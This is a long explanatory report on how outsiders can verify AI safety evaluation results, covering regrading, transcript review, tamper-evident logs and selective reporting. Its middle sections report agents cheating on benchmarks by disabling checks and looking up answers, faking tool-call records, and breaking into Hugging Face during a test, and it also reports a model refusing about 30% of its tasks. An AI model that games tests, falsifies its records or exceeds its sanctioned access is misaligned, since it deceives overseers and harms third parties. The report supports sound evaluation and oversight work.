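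The website's display can also hide disagreements. By default, it shows one score for each model and benchmark, which is the median if there are several results. For LLaMA 65B, the median of 63.7 and 48.8 would be 56.25, a score that neither harness produced. Readers have to switch on a more detailed view to see the separate results, and anyone who cites a safety rate from the website should check that view first.

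### Safety tests and collections of item-level results

Most results in these collections measure capability. On May 4, 2026, none of the 25 benchmarks with the most results in Every Eval Ever was mainly a safety test. Two of them, both versions of RewardBench, include a safety score among several others.

Counting benchmarks gives a different impression from counting results. The EvalEval Coalition's website counts 311 benchmarks for aiXamine, a suite of safety and security tests, but one for AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks. The difference reflects how finely each project divides its tests and is a poor measure of how much testing anyone has done.

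Any estimate of the safety share also depends on how benchmarks are labelled. *Evaluation Cards* used a language model to sort benchmarks into categories by name alone, and people then reviewed the results. The reviewers moved AlignBench from safety to reasoning and general ability, and added a safety label to CyBench, a cybersecurity test that the model had filed only under software engineering. Someone who doesn't count hacking ability as part of safety would get a lower estimate.

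In June, the developer was the only source for 0.8% of safety results, against 15.1% of results for agents. The low safety figure is only partly reassuring, because independent testers can't report on tests they are unable to run. Many of the rates in a system card come from private test sets, such as the jailbreaks OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, and outsiders can rarely report a second score on those. The EvalEval Coalition also warns policymakers that where the ledger is blank, "absence of a result is not evidence of safety".

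A smaller collection with item-level results is more useful for checking a safety score than a large one without them. HELM is the best public example. Stanford NLP hosts a directory of its runs with a folder for each test and model, including September 2024 runs of a social bias test on GPT-4o and other models. The run files contain the prompts and answers, so an outsider can regrade the answers as well as recompute the total.

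In AIMS, another Stanford group has turned HELM's safety runs into tables of items and models. The *HarmBench* page covers 400 harmful requests and 81 models. The *SimpleSafetyTests* page has 100 blunt requests about severe harms, and the *XSTest* page has 450 prompts that show whether a model also refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Having HarmBench and XSTest results for the same models is valuable because a model that refuses everything would do well on the first and badly on the second. But AIMS marks all three tests as saturated, meaning they no longer separate the strongest models well.

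OpenEval, now run by the non-profit Open Eval Commons, also collects individual model responses. By contrast, *Evaluation Cards* describes the Benchmarking Hub of Epoch AI, a research group, as a collection of scores for hundreds of models, which Epoch combines into one index of capability.

| Collection | Typical entry | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | A score reported in a paper or on a leaderboard | Compare scores, and recompute or regrade the few with instance files |
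| *Evaluation Cards* | The same kind of score with cleaned-up names and warning flags | Find missing settings and conflicting scores |
| HELM run folders | The files of one run, with prompts and answers | Recompute and regrade |
| AIMS | A table of results by item and model | Recompute |
| OpenEval | One answer with its prompt and score | Recompute and regrade |

Matching results across these collections requires more than the name of the test. The original HarmBench applies 16 kinds of attack to its requests and uses its own grading model, while HELM sends the requests directly and uses a different grader. A model could refuse nearly every direct request and still comply under attack, so its "HarmBench score" from HELM may look much better than its score from the original procedure. A ledger that recorded only the benchmark's name would make the two testers' results appear to conflict, even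 though they had run different tests.

The collections also copy from one another. AIMS's three safety tables come from HELM's runs, and Every Eval Ever lists the Stanford centre behind HELM as the source of 4,712 results. A refusal rate that appears in several ledgers may therefore come from one evaluator who tested the model once, so readers need to trace each entry to its run before treating the agreement as confirmation.

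## Checking recorded results without calling the model again

An outsider who has the hypothetical developer's main record and instance file can check the 96% figure without sending the model any new requests. Recomputing the figure takes a few lines of code, and regrading the responses takes a judge model or human readers. Reading the transcripts of long agent runs takes the most work.

### Recomputing the total

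The main record lists 500 rows, so the instance file should have 500 lines with 500 different identifiers, and these should match the list of test items. A harness that retries a request after a timeout may write the same item twice. Missing items can distort the rate more. If the full test had 520 requests and the file is missing 20, the full test's rate could be anywhere from 92.3% (480 of 520), if the model complied with all 20, to 96.2% (500 of 520), if it declined them all. To find such gaps, the outsider needs a list of items from outside the developer's file, which may not exist for a private test set.

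The outsider then adds up the item scores and calculates a confidence interval, a range that shows how precisely 500 items can pin down the rate. The Wilson interval works well for rates close to 0% or 100%. If the model declined a share p of n requests, the ends of the interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 480 of 500, this gives 93.9% to 97.4%.

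The formula assumes that the items are independent. Suppose the developer wrote five versions of each of only 100 requests, and the model always treated the five versions alike. The test would then contain 100 independent results, and the interval would widen to between 90.2% and 98.4%. A reader could spot the repeated requests in the instance file but not in the total.

Some evaluators publish enough for anyone to check their recorded results without calling the model again. Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) describes a public log viewer that shows the prompt, response and score for every question. The viewer is behind a CAPTCHA to keep the answers out of training data.

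Recomputing can also expose errors in figures that look ordinary. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led from Princeton University, compares AI agents by accuracy and cost. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and released all the logs. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, used those logs to recalculate the costs. HAL's software had logged some model calls at two levels and counted both in its total. In 70 of 134 runs, the reported usage was exactly double the real figure. HAL listed one run at $149.98 that had cost $74.99, and either amount is plausible for fifty tasks. The errors changed the ranking because they did not affect every run equally, and 46 runs had the right figure.

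### Regrading with the benchmark's own rule

Regrading is simplest when the scoring rule is code, because an outsider can apply the same rule to the stored actions. Liu did this for TAU-bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles flight bookings for a simulated customer. HAL had run nine models with two scaffolds (the prompts, tools and control code that turn a model into an agent). On the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, the general-purpose scaffold scored 13 percentage points below the one written for the benchmark.

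The benchmark's grader runs only when a conversation formally ends, and the general-purpose scaffold often stopped without formally ending the conversation. The grader had therefore scored only 51% of that scaffold's conversations, compared with 98% of the other scaffold's. HAL had stored the unscored conversations as failures.

Liu replayed the recorded actions in the benchmark's software and graded the missing conversations. The general-purpose scaffold's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which closed the gap. Among 27 runs with the two scaffolds, 48 of the 351 pairwise rankings reversed. Most of the gain came from tasks that only require looking something up, which the benchmark marks as passed whenever the agent leaves the database unchanged. On tasks that require a change to the database, accuracy rose only from 0.28 to 0.33.

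HAL's maintainers confirmed the errors within five weeks and added warnings to the leaderboard, but they have not changed the old scores. Liu also made a mistake in the first count, treating 73 graded conversations as ungraded, and later posted a correction.

Newer grading code can introduce new errors. τ²-bench, a later benchmark in the same family, has a command for rescoring old files. When Liu ran it on four files from its telecom test, the command misidentified the type of agent and rebuilt the test without the customer's tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the command's output looked normal. An outsider can guard against this by first regrading items whose scores nobody disputes. Liu's replay of HAL's grader reproduced the recorded score for all 1,951 conversations that HAL had graded.

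### Regrading with people or another judge

The outsider needs human readers or a second judge model to regrade the invented refusal test. Suppose, as before, that human readers find harmful instructions in 15 of the 480 "refusals" and agree with the judge about everything else.

| | Readers: declined | Readers: complied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: declined | 465 | 15 | 480 |
| Judge: complied | 0 | 20 | 20 |
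| Total | 465 | 35 | 500 |

The readers and the judge agree on 485 of 500 items, or 97%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who marked every item "declined" without reading it would agree with the judge 96% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.97, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the readers each kept their own totals but assigned their verdicts at random. The judge marked 96% of items "declined" and the readers 93%, so pₑ is (0.96 × 0.93) + (0.04 × 0.07), or 0.8956. Kappa is 0.0744 ÷ 0.1044, or 0.71. Perfect agreement would give 1, and the person who marked everything "declined" would get 0. Kappa is still 0.71 without the 12 requests that a filter blocked, which have no answer to read.

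Kappa doesn't show the direction of the disagreements, so anyone who publishes a kappa should publish the table with it. The 15 disagreements in this table all lower the refusal rate, from 96% to 93%. If the readers had instead moved 8 items from "declined" to "complied" and 7 the other way, kappa would be lower, at 0.62, but the refusal rate would barely change (95.8%).

Reading a sample saves time but leaves a lot of uncertainty. If people read a random 100 of the 480 "refusals" and found 3 mistakes, the best estimate would be about 14 mistakes in all. The 95% interval would be about 5 to 41 mistakes, so the corrected refusal rate could be from 87.8% to 95%.

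### SimpleAudit and scores without an answer key

Human labels are often unavailable for safety tests in smaller languages or specialised fields. Gautam and colleagues built the open-source tool SimpleAudit for such cases and used it in their Norwegian tests. For each run, it stores the names of the tested model, auditor and judge, the settings, the versions of the scenarios and rubric, the full transcript, the verdict and the score. The researchers published these files with their analysis code, so others can recompute their results.

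The judge rates each conversation from 0 for the most severe failure to 4 for the safest outcome, and SimpleAudit converts the average to a scale of 0 to 100. It reports the share of critical failures separately, because a good average can hide a few terrible answers.

Gautam and colleagues had no correct verdicts to compare the scores against, so they checked whether the scores behaved as a safety measure should. They paired ordinary models of three sizes with "abliterated" copies, which had been altered to stop refusing. With the more reliable local judges and auditors, a random run of the ordinary model outscored a random run of its altered copy with a probability between 0.89 and 1.00, where random scoring would give 0.5. This test is fairly easy because the altered copies have lost their refusals, so it doesn't show that the tool can rank two ordinary models that are close in safety.

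They also used partial η² to measure how much each part of the test contributed to the variation in scores. This is the variation linked to one part divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation, so the values need not add up to 1. The tested model had the largest effect (0.52), but the effects of the auditor (0.28) and the judge (0.25) were also substantial.

Averaging repeated runs made the scores steadier. For ordinary models, a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points, while an average of nine runs differed by 0.9. Some of that smaller difference is expected because the nine runs are among the ten.

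Gautam and colleagues reported exact matches and missed critical cases, not kappa, when they compared judges of different sizes. The reliable judges often disagreed by one step on the scale but rarely about whether a failure was critical. The researchers therefore recommend comparing models under one judge rather than quoting a single model's score.

The auditor's influence is harder to check from records than the judge's. A new judge can grade an old conversation, but a new auditor would have asked different questions, so testing its influence requires new conversations with the model. When the researchers added GPT-5 as an auditor and judge, the auditor's η² rose to 0.39 and the judge's fell to 0.18, so regrading can't test the larger influence.

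Some scores depend even more on the judge. The researchers ran the same checks on Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic that scores conversations on 38 qualities. Its "concerning" score passed, but for its "admirable" score, η² was 0.26 for the judge and 0.20 for the tested model.

In a trial comparison for public-sector use, SimpleAudit gave the 27-billion-parameter version of Borealis 43.7 points, against 37.6 for Google's Gemma 3 of the same size. Borealis also had fewer critical failures, 15.3% against 22.8%. But an agency that saw only the overall score would miss that Borealis had more critical failures than Gemma on the language scenarios at three of the four sizes tested.

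### Shortcuts and faults in agent transcripts

An agent may take hundreds of steps on a task, but most benchmarks reduce them to a pass or a fail. The transcript can show that an agent passed without doing the task, or failed for reasons unrelated to its ability.

Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search 1,634 HAL transcripts and found eight cases where an agent looked up the benchmark's answers online. A separate search of the TAU-bench logs showed that one scaffold's built-in examples included real test items, so the team excluded all of that scaffold's results from its analysis.

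SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, has had similar trouble. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, says users found agents searching a project's version history for later code. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI reported on a search for cheating in the centre's past transcripts. Several reviewer models read each transcript, often with the task's solution beside it, and rated how likely it was that the agent had cheated. People then checked every case of successful cheating.

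| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code just to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

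The shares are minimums, because the search may have missed some cases. They are also averages over several models. CAISI found that OpenAI's o4-mini accounted for all five cases of disabled checks and test-specific code. Counting those as failures would lower its score on the 498 tasks by one percentage point and leave the other models' scores unchanged. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, and none succeeded.

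The people who submit results can cheat as well. The research site DebugML describes Meerkat, a tool that looks for patterns across many transcripts, and reports that the tool found "widespread developer cheating on a top agent benchmark". The organisers of Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work on the command line, have tightened its rules after finding several cases. According to their *Leaderboard integrity update*, submitters must supply transcripts for all passing attempts. The organisers score an attempt as zero if the agent exploited a loophole, and remove submissions that involve cheating. Because the transcript rule covers only passing attempts, it would not help outsiders find faults that make capable agents fail.

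Such faults are common. In three of HAL's benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which logs revealed that scores were too low. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks from the independent evaluator METR, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Overly strict grading on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. Kirgis and colleagues also examined TAU-bench Airline themselves. They estimate that faulty and ambiguous tasks led to an underestimate of nearly 50% in the best agents' reliability, measured as passing the same task five times out of five.

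In a safety test, underestimating a model's capabilities can be more dangerous than overestimating them, because a model that could help with an attack may appear unable to. UK AISI researchers looked for this kind of problem in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) recounts that they reviewed 6,390 transcripts and found that one model had refused about 30% of its tasks.

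Full transcripts are more useful than summaries for this work. In a test described in the same 2026 paper, a model searching for known flaws in a science benchmark found 83.3% of them without transcripts and 91.7% with them. On another benchmark, where only summaries were available, the benefit was inconsistent. Faults can still go unnoticed when full transcripts are available. HAL's team searched its TAU-bench logs and found the leaked test items, but did not report that half of one scaffold's conversations had gone ungraded, a problem Liu raised almost a year later.

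### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

Stored records were especially important after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The researchers could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

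The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unsanctioned message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they could reconstruct how the agents had worked together. They estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main evidence of motive was the reasoning in the transcripts, which suggested that the agents chiefly wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked. The researchers could not have inferred how many agents took part, or why, from the test's pass rates.

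The choice of transcripts affected what the researchers could conclude. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI added a set of 1,196, selected by a simple search for use of the message board. To test the coverage, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity in the period. However, many transcripts were missing small parts, and OpenAI had set the dates the investigation covered.

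The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data for an early chart. METR could not rule out that it had also misled the researchers on purpose.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the record of a tool call, so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR found no agent that had edited a finished transcript, but could not rule this out.

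Records can also be wrong without any intent to deceive. Liu found that HAL's software had added the grader's actions to the agent's in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, yet the record listed every step of the correct solution as the agent's own. Liu could detect this because the raw logs still showed which calls the agent had made.

A dishonest developer would be harder to catch. The hypothetical developer could have collected its answers from an older, more cautious model and labelled them "Model A", and the file could still pass all of these checks. Protection against tampering could show that nobody had changed the file since a certain date, but not that the answers came from Model A.

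## Showing that records were not altered and that no runs are missing

The hypothetical developer's file could pass every check described so far even if someone had edited it after the test, or if the developer had run the test ten times and kept only the best result. Cryptography can expose later edits, but missing runs are harder to detect because no calculation on a file can show what somebody left out of it.

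### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

The checksum in the sample record is a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common way to calculate one, gives a 64-character code whatever the size of the file. The text "hello world" gives a code beginning b94d27b9, while "Hello World" gives one beginning a591a6d4. SHA-256 is designed to make it infeasible to find two files with the same code, or to work back from a code to an unknown file.

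A developer can therefore publish the hash of its 500 answers today and the answers themselves next year, and readers can check that nobody changed them in between. This is useful for private test sets because the hash doesn't reveal the prompts. It doesn't hide content that people can guess, though. Anyone could hash "declined" and "complied" and see which hash matches that of a hidden verdict. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, a guide to building a tamper-evident public directory, rejects plain hashes of email addresses for the same reason. Adding a long random string to each verdict before hashing it would prevent this.

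A digital signature shows who vouches for a file. The signer uses a secret key to produce a code for the file, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code against the file. If someone changes the file, the check fails. Readers still need to know whose key it is. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), a paper on audit records for AI systems, treats identity and public monitoring as necessary for signatures to mean much in practice. The developer can also alter the file later and sign it again with the same key.

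To create a trusted timestamp, an independent service adds the time to a file's hash and signs both. This shows that the file existed by then, so the developer can't backdate it without the service's help. The timestamp doesn't show when the run took place. A developer could also get timestamps for ten different files and later reveal only one.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the record before it. If someone edits record 300, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 301. Hiding the edit requires rewriting every later record, which changes the last hash in the chain. Anyone who kept a copy of the old last hash can then detect the change. If no outsider has a copy, the ledger's keeper can rewrite the whole chain undetected. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) also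 states that detection depends on preserving the log's summary hashes and exporting them.

Checking an old record against the last hash of a long chain means working through everything in between. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. The keeper hashes every record, then hashes those codes in pairs, and continues until one code, the root, remains. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, use an example with seven records, here called r0 to r6:

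```
               root
            /        \
          k            l
        /   \        /   \
       g     h      i     j
      / \   / \    / \    |
     a   b c   d  e   f   |
     |   | |   |  |   |   |
    r0  r1 r2 r3  r4  r5  r6
```

To prove that r3 is in the log, the keeper supplies the codes c, g and l, which form an inclusion proof. The reader hashes r3 to get d, combines c and d to get h, combines g and h to get k, and combines k and l to get a root. If this root matches the published one, r3 is in the log.

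Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576, so a reader can confirm that a record is in a log of a million from about 20 hashes, without seeing the other records. Twenty SHA-256 hashes take up 640 bytes.

The tree can also provide a consistency proof, which shows that the keeper has only added records. When the log held r0 to r3, its root was k. A reader who kept k needs only l to calculate the new root. If the result matches the root the log now gives, the four old records are still there, unchanged and in the same order.

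Neither proof shows that a reader has found everything relevant. A record would still have a valid inclusion proof after a later entry retracted it. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* explains that a log can't prove it returned every match, so a search tool could leave out a bad result. To find every logged run on Model A, a reader has to download and search the whole log.

### Certificate Transparency and outside witnesses

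Certificate Transparency, which protects web browsing, is the established model for such logs. A browser uses a certificate to check that a site is genuine, but a careless or compromised issuer could give a thief a certificate for a bank's site. Issuers therefore submit certificates to public logs and receive a signed timestamp for each, which browsers can require. The bank can watch the logs for certificates it never requested. The system now covers billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026), which proposes similar logs for the actions of AI agents.

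Laurie and colleagues stress that certificate logs let the people concerned find bad certificates but don't prevent them. A bank, for example, can spot a bad certificate for its own site because it knows which certificates it asked for. As Transparency.dev puts it, "Lies can also be recorded in logs", so someone who can recognise a lie has to read them. In an evaluation ledger, a tester could spot a false record filed under its own name. But when a developer tests its own model privately, no outsider has the first-hand knowledge needed to do this.

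A dishonest keeper could also maintain two logs. The regulator would see the one that includes an embarrassing run, and the public would see the one that leaves it out. Each log would pass its own checks. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

Outside witnesses reduce the need for that trust. A witness stores the last root it signed for a log, and signs a new one only after a consistency proof shows that entries have only been added. Valsorda's directory requires signatures from two of three witnesses. Two conflicting versions would need four signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. An honest witness would refuse to sign the second, because the keeper couldn't produce a consistency proof between them.

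The witnesses have to be independent of the keeper. Valsorda's organisation, Geomys, runs both the directory and one of its three witnesses. If Geomys were dishonest, it could sign two conflicting versions of the directory and show one to each of the other witnesses, neither of which would see a conflict. An evaluation ledger with a two-of-three rule should therefore use three outside organisations as witnesses, though these may be difficult to find at present. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 witness devices held by different custodians, but a single team, TrustFabric, is responsible for the network.

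Verification can also fail because of flaws in the checking software. OSV's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026) describes one in a library for Sigstore, a widely used signing system. When a user required confirmation from several logs, the library could count one compromised log more than once.

### Evaluation projects that sign or log their runs

Some evaluation projects have adopted parts of these methods, while others have only planned to. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed standard for testing agents, acknowledges that its current reports are unsigned files, which anyone who handles them could edit.

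In *MemStrata*, a company's test of its own memory system for chatbots, Yadav (2026) published signed lists of hashes that cover the exact request for each question. When Yadav sent the same 500 requests to the model again, 467 answers were identical, and the score rose from 463 correct to 464. Readers can use the lists to confirm that they have the same requests, but the software that chose the material in those requests remains private.

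*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) reports a pilot study with only a few questions and proposes a blockchain, a log that many computers can hold and check, for larger tests involving several organisations. Participants would first submit a hash of their work and reveal the work later, so nobody could change it in between without being detected. *Attestable Audits* (2025) addresses the separate problem of proving which model produced an answer by running safety benchmarks inside special hardware that provides evidence of which program it ran.

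In hardware testing, *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) links every number it reports to the underlying observation by its hash. Hardware testers can also check whether some results are true. When a chip multiplies two large tables of numbers, a quick random check catches a wrong product at least half the time, and repeating it makes a missed error very unlikely. AI evaluators have no such check for a chatbot's refusal, because an invented "I can't help with that" looks the same as a real one.

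### A research ledger from quantitative finance

*Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes one of the more complete working designs, a system from quantitative finance in which a language model proposes trading rules and fixed code tests them on past prices. A model can propose thousands of rules in a night, and some will look profitable by luck. Safety testers face a similar problem if they try many settings and publish the best result.

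The system works in these steps:

1. Before testing any rule, it hashes the goals, the versions of the testing code, the assumed trading costs, the number of trials allowed and the pass criteria into a "contract". Changing any of these starts a new campaign.
2. The model submits each rule as structured data. The system refuses duplicates and near-duplicates before they use up a trial, so a budget of 50 trials means 50 distinct ideas.
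3. The system tests the rules on an early period of data. At most three go on to a second period, where the statistical test becomes stricter as the shortlist gets longer.
4. A final period, the holdout, stays closed until a person asks to open it. The system first writes a permanent receipt. If it crashes after that, the holdout still counts as used.

Every proposal, refusal, trial, crash and receipt goes into a hash chain. If anyone edits, removes or reorders an entry, the campaign stops. For data that do not exist yet, the ledger also stores hashes of the plan and of the code that will decide the verdict. The system writes a receipt before reading any of the data and judges each campaign only once.

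The holdout led the system to reject a rule for selling options on QQQ, a fund that tracks large technology companies. The rule's Sharpe ratio, which compares average profit with its variability, was 2.94 in the first period and 3.34 in the second, but 0.26 in the holdout. A researcher able to stop after the second period could have published an impressive result.

In the same case, the campaign's plan had been saved in a temporary folder and was gone when the time came to open the holdout. Because a hash can verify a file but can't recover it, Zhang had to reconstruct the plan and check that it reproduced the earlier results to six decimal places. The system now saves the contract with the ledger.

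Zhang reports every campaign, including the many failures, but supplies the full records only on request. Outsiders can verify the chain in the public example, but they have to rely on Zhang's word that the list of campaigns is complete.

A safety tester could copy much of the design. The hypothetical developer would put hashes of its 500 test items, the judge's instructions and the scoring code into a ledger with outside witnesses. It would then add an entry announcing the run before sending the first request. If it abandoned the run halfway, that entry would still be in the ledger.

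### The best of ten runs

Hashes and signatures protect whatever the developer records, whether true or false. Yadav acknowledges that they do not stop a dishonest reporter from inventing a run or picking favourable outcomes outside the logged system. Picking outcomes is harder to detect than inventing a run, because the published run can be genuine.

Suppose a model's true refusal rate is 95% and the developer runs the 500 items ten times. Chance alone spreads the results around 95%, with a standard deviation of

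√(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 500) = 0.0097, or about 0.97 percentage points

The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best of ten runs should therefore score about 95 + (1.54 × 0.97), or 96.5%. The apparent rate of harmful answers falls from 5% to 3.5%, although the model is the same.

Under this model, a single run would reach the invented developer's 480 refusals about 18% of the time, and at least one of ten runs would reach it about 86% of the time. A reader who sees only the 480 can't tell whether it came from a single run or was the best of ten, and an ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for the nine runs left out.

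The calculation assumes that every request has the same 95% chance of a refusal. If the model always refused 475 of the requests and always complied with the other 25, all ten runs would score 95% and picking the best one would gain nothing. Real models probably fall between these two cases, so repeating an identical test may gain less than 1.5 points. But a developer can also try different system prompts, judges or versions of the model, which may change the score by more than chance does.

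### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute over selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between two anonymous answers. The leaderboard measures which answers people prefer, so the dispute is only indirect evidence about safety results. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they chose. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. In their simulation, choosing the best of 20 versions raised the expected score by about 50 points.

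The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

The organisers rejected much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit several versions. It puts the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and argues that the simulated gain came from an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ. It also notes that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap.

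The overlap means that the two scores are consistent with equal quality, but it doesn't settle the argument about selection, because a company that can choose the higher score still gains from chance. The organisers' better argument is that votes keep arriving after release, so the effect of early luck shrinks. They had also replied that "we only publish the score for the model they release publicly". The programmer Simon Willison objected that this didn't address the paper's point.

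Singh and colleagues asked the organisers to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions. Arena's current policy, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version. However, nobody can stop a test of a public model once it has begun, and a model tested before release keeps a "preliminary" label until enough new votes arrive. A refusal rate in a system card has no such correction, so a rate of 96.5% that was high by chance will stand unless someone repeats the test.

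### Registration, run numbers and billing records

The most direct remedy is for the developer to register a plan for its runs before they start. The plan would specify the model snapshot, the items, the judge and the scoring rule, as well as how many runs the developer will make and how it will combine them.

Zhu and Zhang (2026; a different Zhang), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, show why the plan should also set the scoring rule in advance. They asked a judge model to rank ten candidates and repeated 100 such requests a day later. They had decided beforehand that at least 99% of the full rankings must match, but only 78 of the 100 did. In the same data, the judge's top choice matched 95% of the time, and pairs of candidates kept the same order 98.6% of the time. If they had chosen the measure afterwards, they could have described the judge as almost perfectly stable.

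When a plan has to change, a good record shows both versions. In one comparison, Yadav gave the model each user's full chat history instead of the extracts that the company's system selects. Yadav had planned to trim histories that were too long, but decided during the run, before any grading, to repeat the 35 trimmed cases with the full text. The full-history method scored 466 under the original plan and 464 after the change, against 463 for the company's system. The change slightly favoured the company's system, so it helps that readers can see both scores.

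Registration alone doesn't stop a developer from running the test secretly first and registering only once it likes the result. Zhang's system can avoid this when it registers a plan for prices that don't exist yet. For a safety test, an outside group could withhold the test items until the developer has registered. A developer could also register ten plans and report only one, but readers would see the other nine in a public ledger.

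Consecutive run numbers would make some omissions visible. If a ledger lists runs 41 and 43 but not 42, readers can ask about the missing run. This works only if the ledger assigns each number before the run starts and the tester records a result or a reason for stopping for every number. Batzner and colleagues use random identifiers, which don't show when a run is missing.

Zhu and Zhang come close to showing that no individual requests are missing. Their software adds to a counter before it sends each request, including retries and requests that fail to connect, so failed calls stay in the total. An interrupted run can resume only if its log matches the start of the original plan. But a tester who controls the counter can still start a second counter or send requests with different software.

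Comparing the ledger with the provider's own records could reveal some of those hidden runs. Ten runs of 500 items produce at least 5,000 requests, so a provider's log showing 5,000 would not match a ledger showing 500. Auditors do something similar when they compare a company's books with its bank statements. The comparison has to go in both directions, because finding every ledger entry in the provider's log shows that those calls took place, but only finding every logged request in the ledger shows that the tester left none out. Published evaluation ledgers do not appear to include this comparison yet.

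A bill alone would be only a rough check, because it may combine test runs with pilots and everyday use. A separate account for each registered evaluation would make the bill easier to match to the ledger, though a tester could still run tests through another account, or through another host if the model is available elsewhere. The method is weakest for system cards, because a company that tests its own model keeps both the ledger and the request logs, and an outsider would need access to its internal systems to compare them.

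## Linking a published safety result to the model a provider serves

Even if the hypothetical developer's ledger is complete and unaltered, the 96% describes only Model A as it ran on November 2, 2026. A customer who uses the same model name a month later gets answers from whatever the developer is running by then. To apply the 96% to those answers, a reader needs a chain of custody, which is a checkable link from the published evaluation to the model that users reach.

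### The layers behind a model name

A model name covers several layers of software, and a provider can change any of them while keeping the name.

The weights change when a provider trains the model further or points an alias to a newer version. Numerical precision is the number of bits used to store each weight. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 50 gigabytes at 4 bits, so rounding the weights to fewer bits, known as quantization, makes the model much cheaper to run. Quantization also slightly alters the model's calculations, which can change a borderline answer from refusal to compliance or the reverse.

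The provider can also add its own system prompt, which outsiders usually can't read, and reword it at any time.

Changes to the safety classifiers can also change a score. In the sample record, a filter blocked 12 of the 500 requests. If the developer later loosened that filter to reduce false alarms, all 12 might reach the model. If the model complied with six, the product's refusal rate would fall from 96% to 94.8% with no change to the weights. Providers also add new checks, such as the monitoring that came with GPT-6 Astra, which can stop an agent's conversation for review. OpenAI describes this monitoring only for its Responses API, but customers can also reach the model through the older Chat Completions API. Two testers could therefore use the same model name with different safeguards.

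Routing determines which model receives a request. The *GPT-5 System Card* describes a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each message. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as when users switched models, and smaller versions of the models took over once a user reached a usage limit. On Anthropic's API, customers can set the fallback for refused requests to "default", which lets Anthropic pick the substitute model for each category of refusal. If Anthropic changed its picks, a different model could answer without any change to the tester's code, though the response shows that a fallback ran.

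Other supporting software can matter as much. In March 2026, OpenAI fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 received images, without renaming the model, and told customers that no action was required. When it made a similar fix to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September, again without renaming them, it recommended rerunning evaluations.

A silent update is one that the provider does not tie to a named version and date. OpenAI announced these image fixes, so they were not silent, but announcing a change doesn't update scores measured before it.

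### Nine developers on a 29-question scorecard

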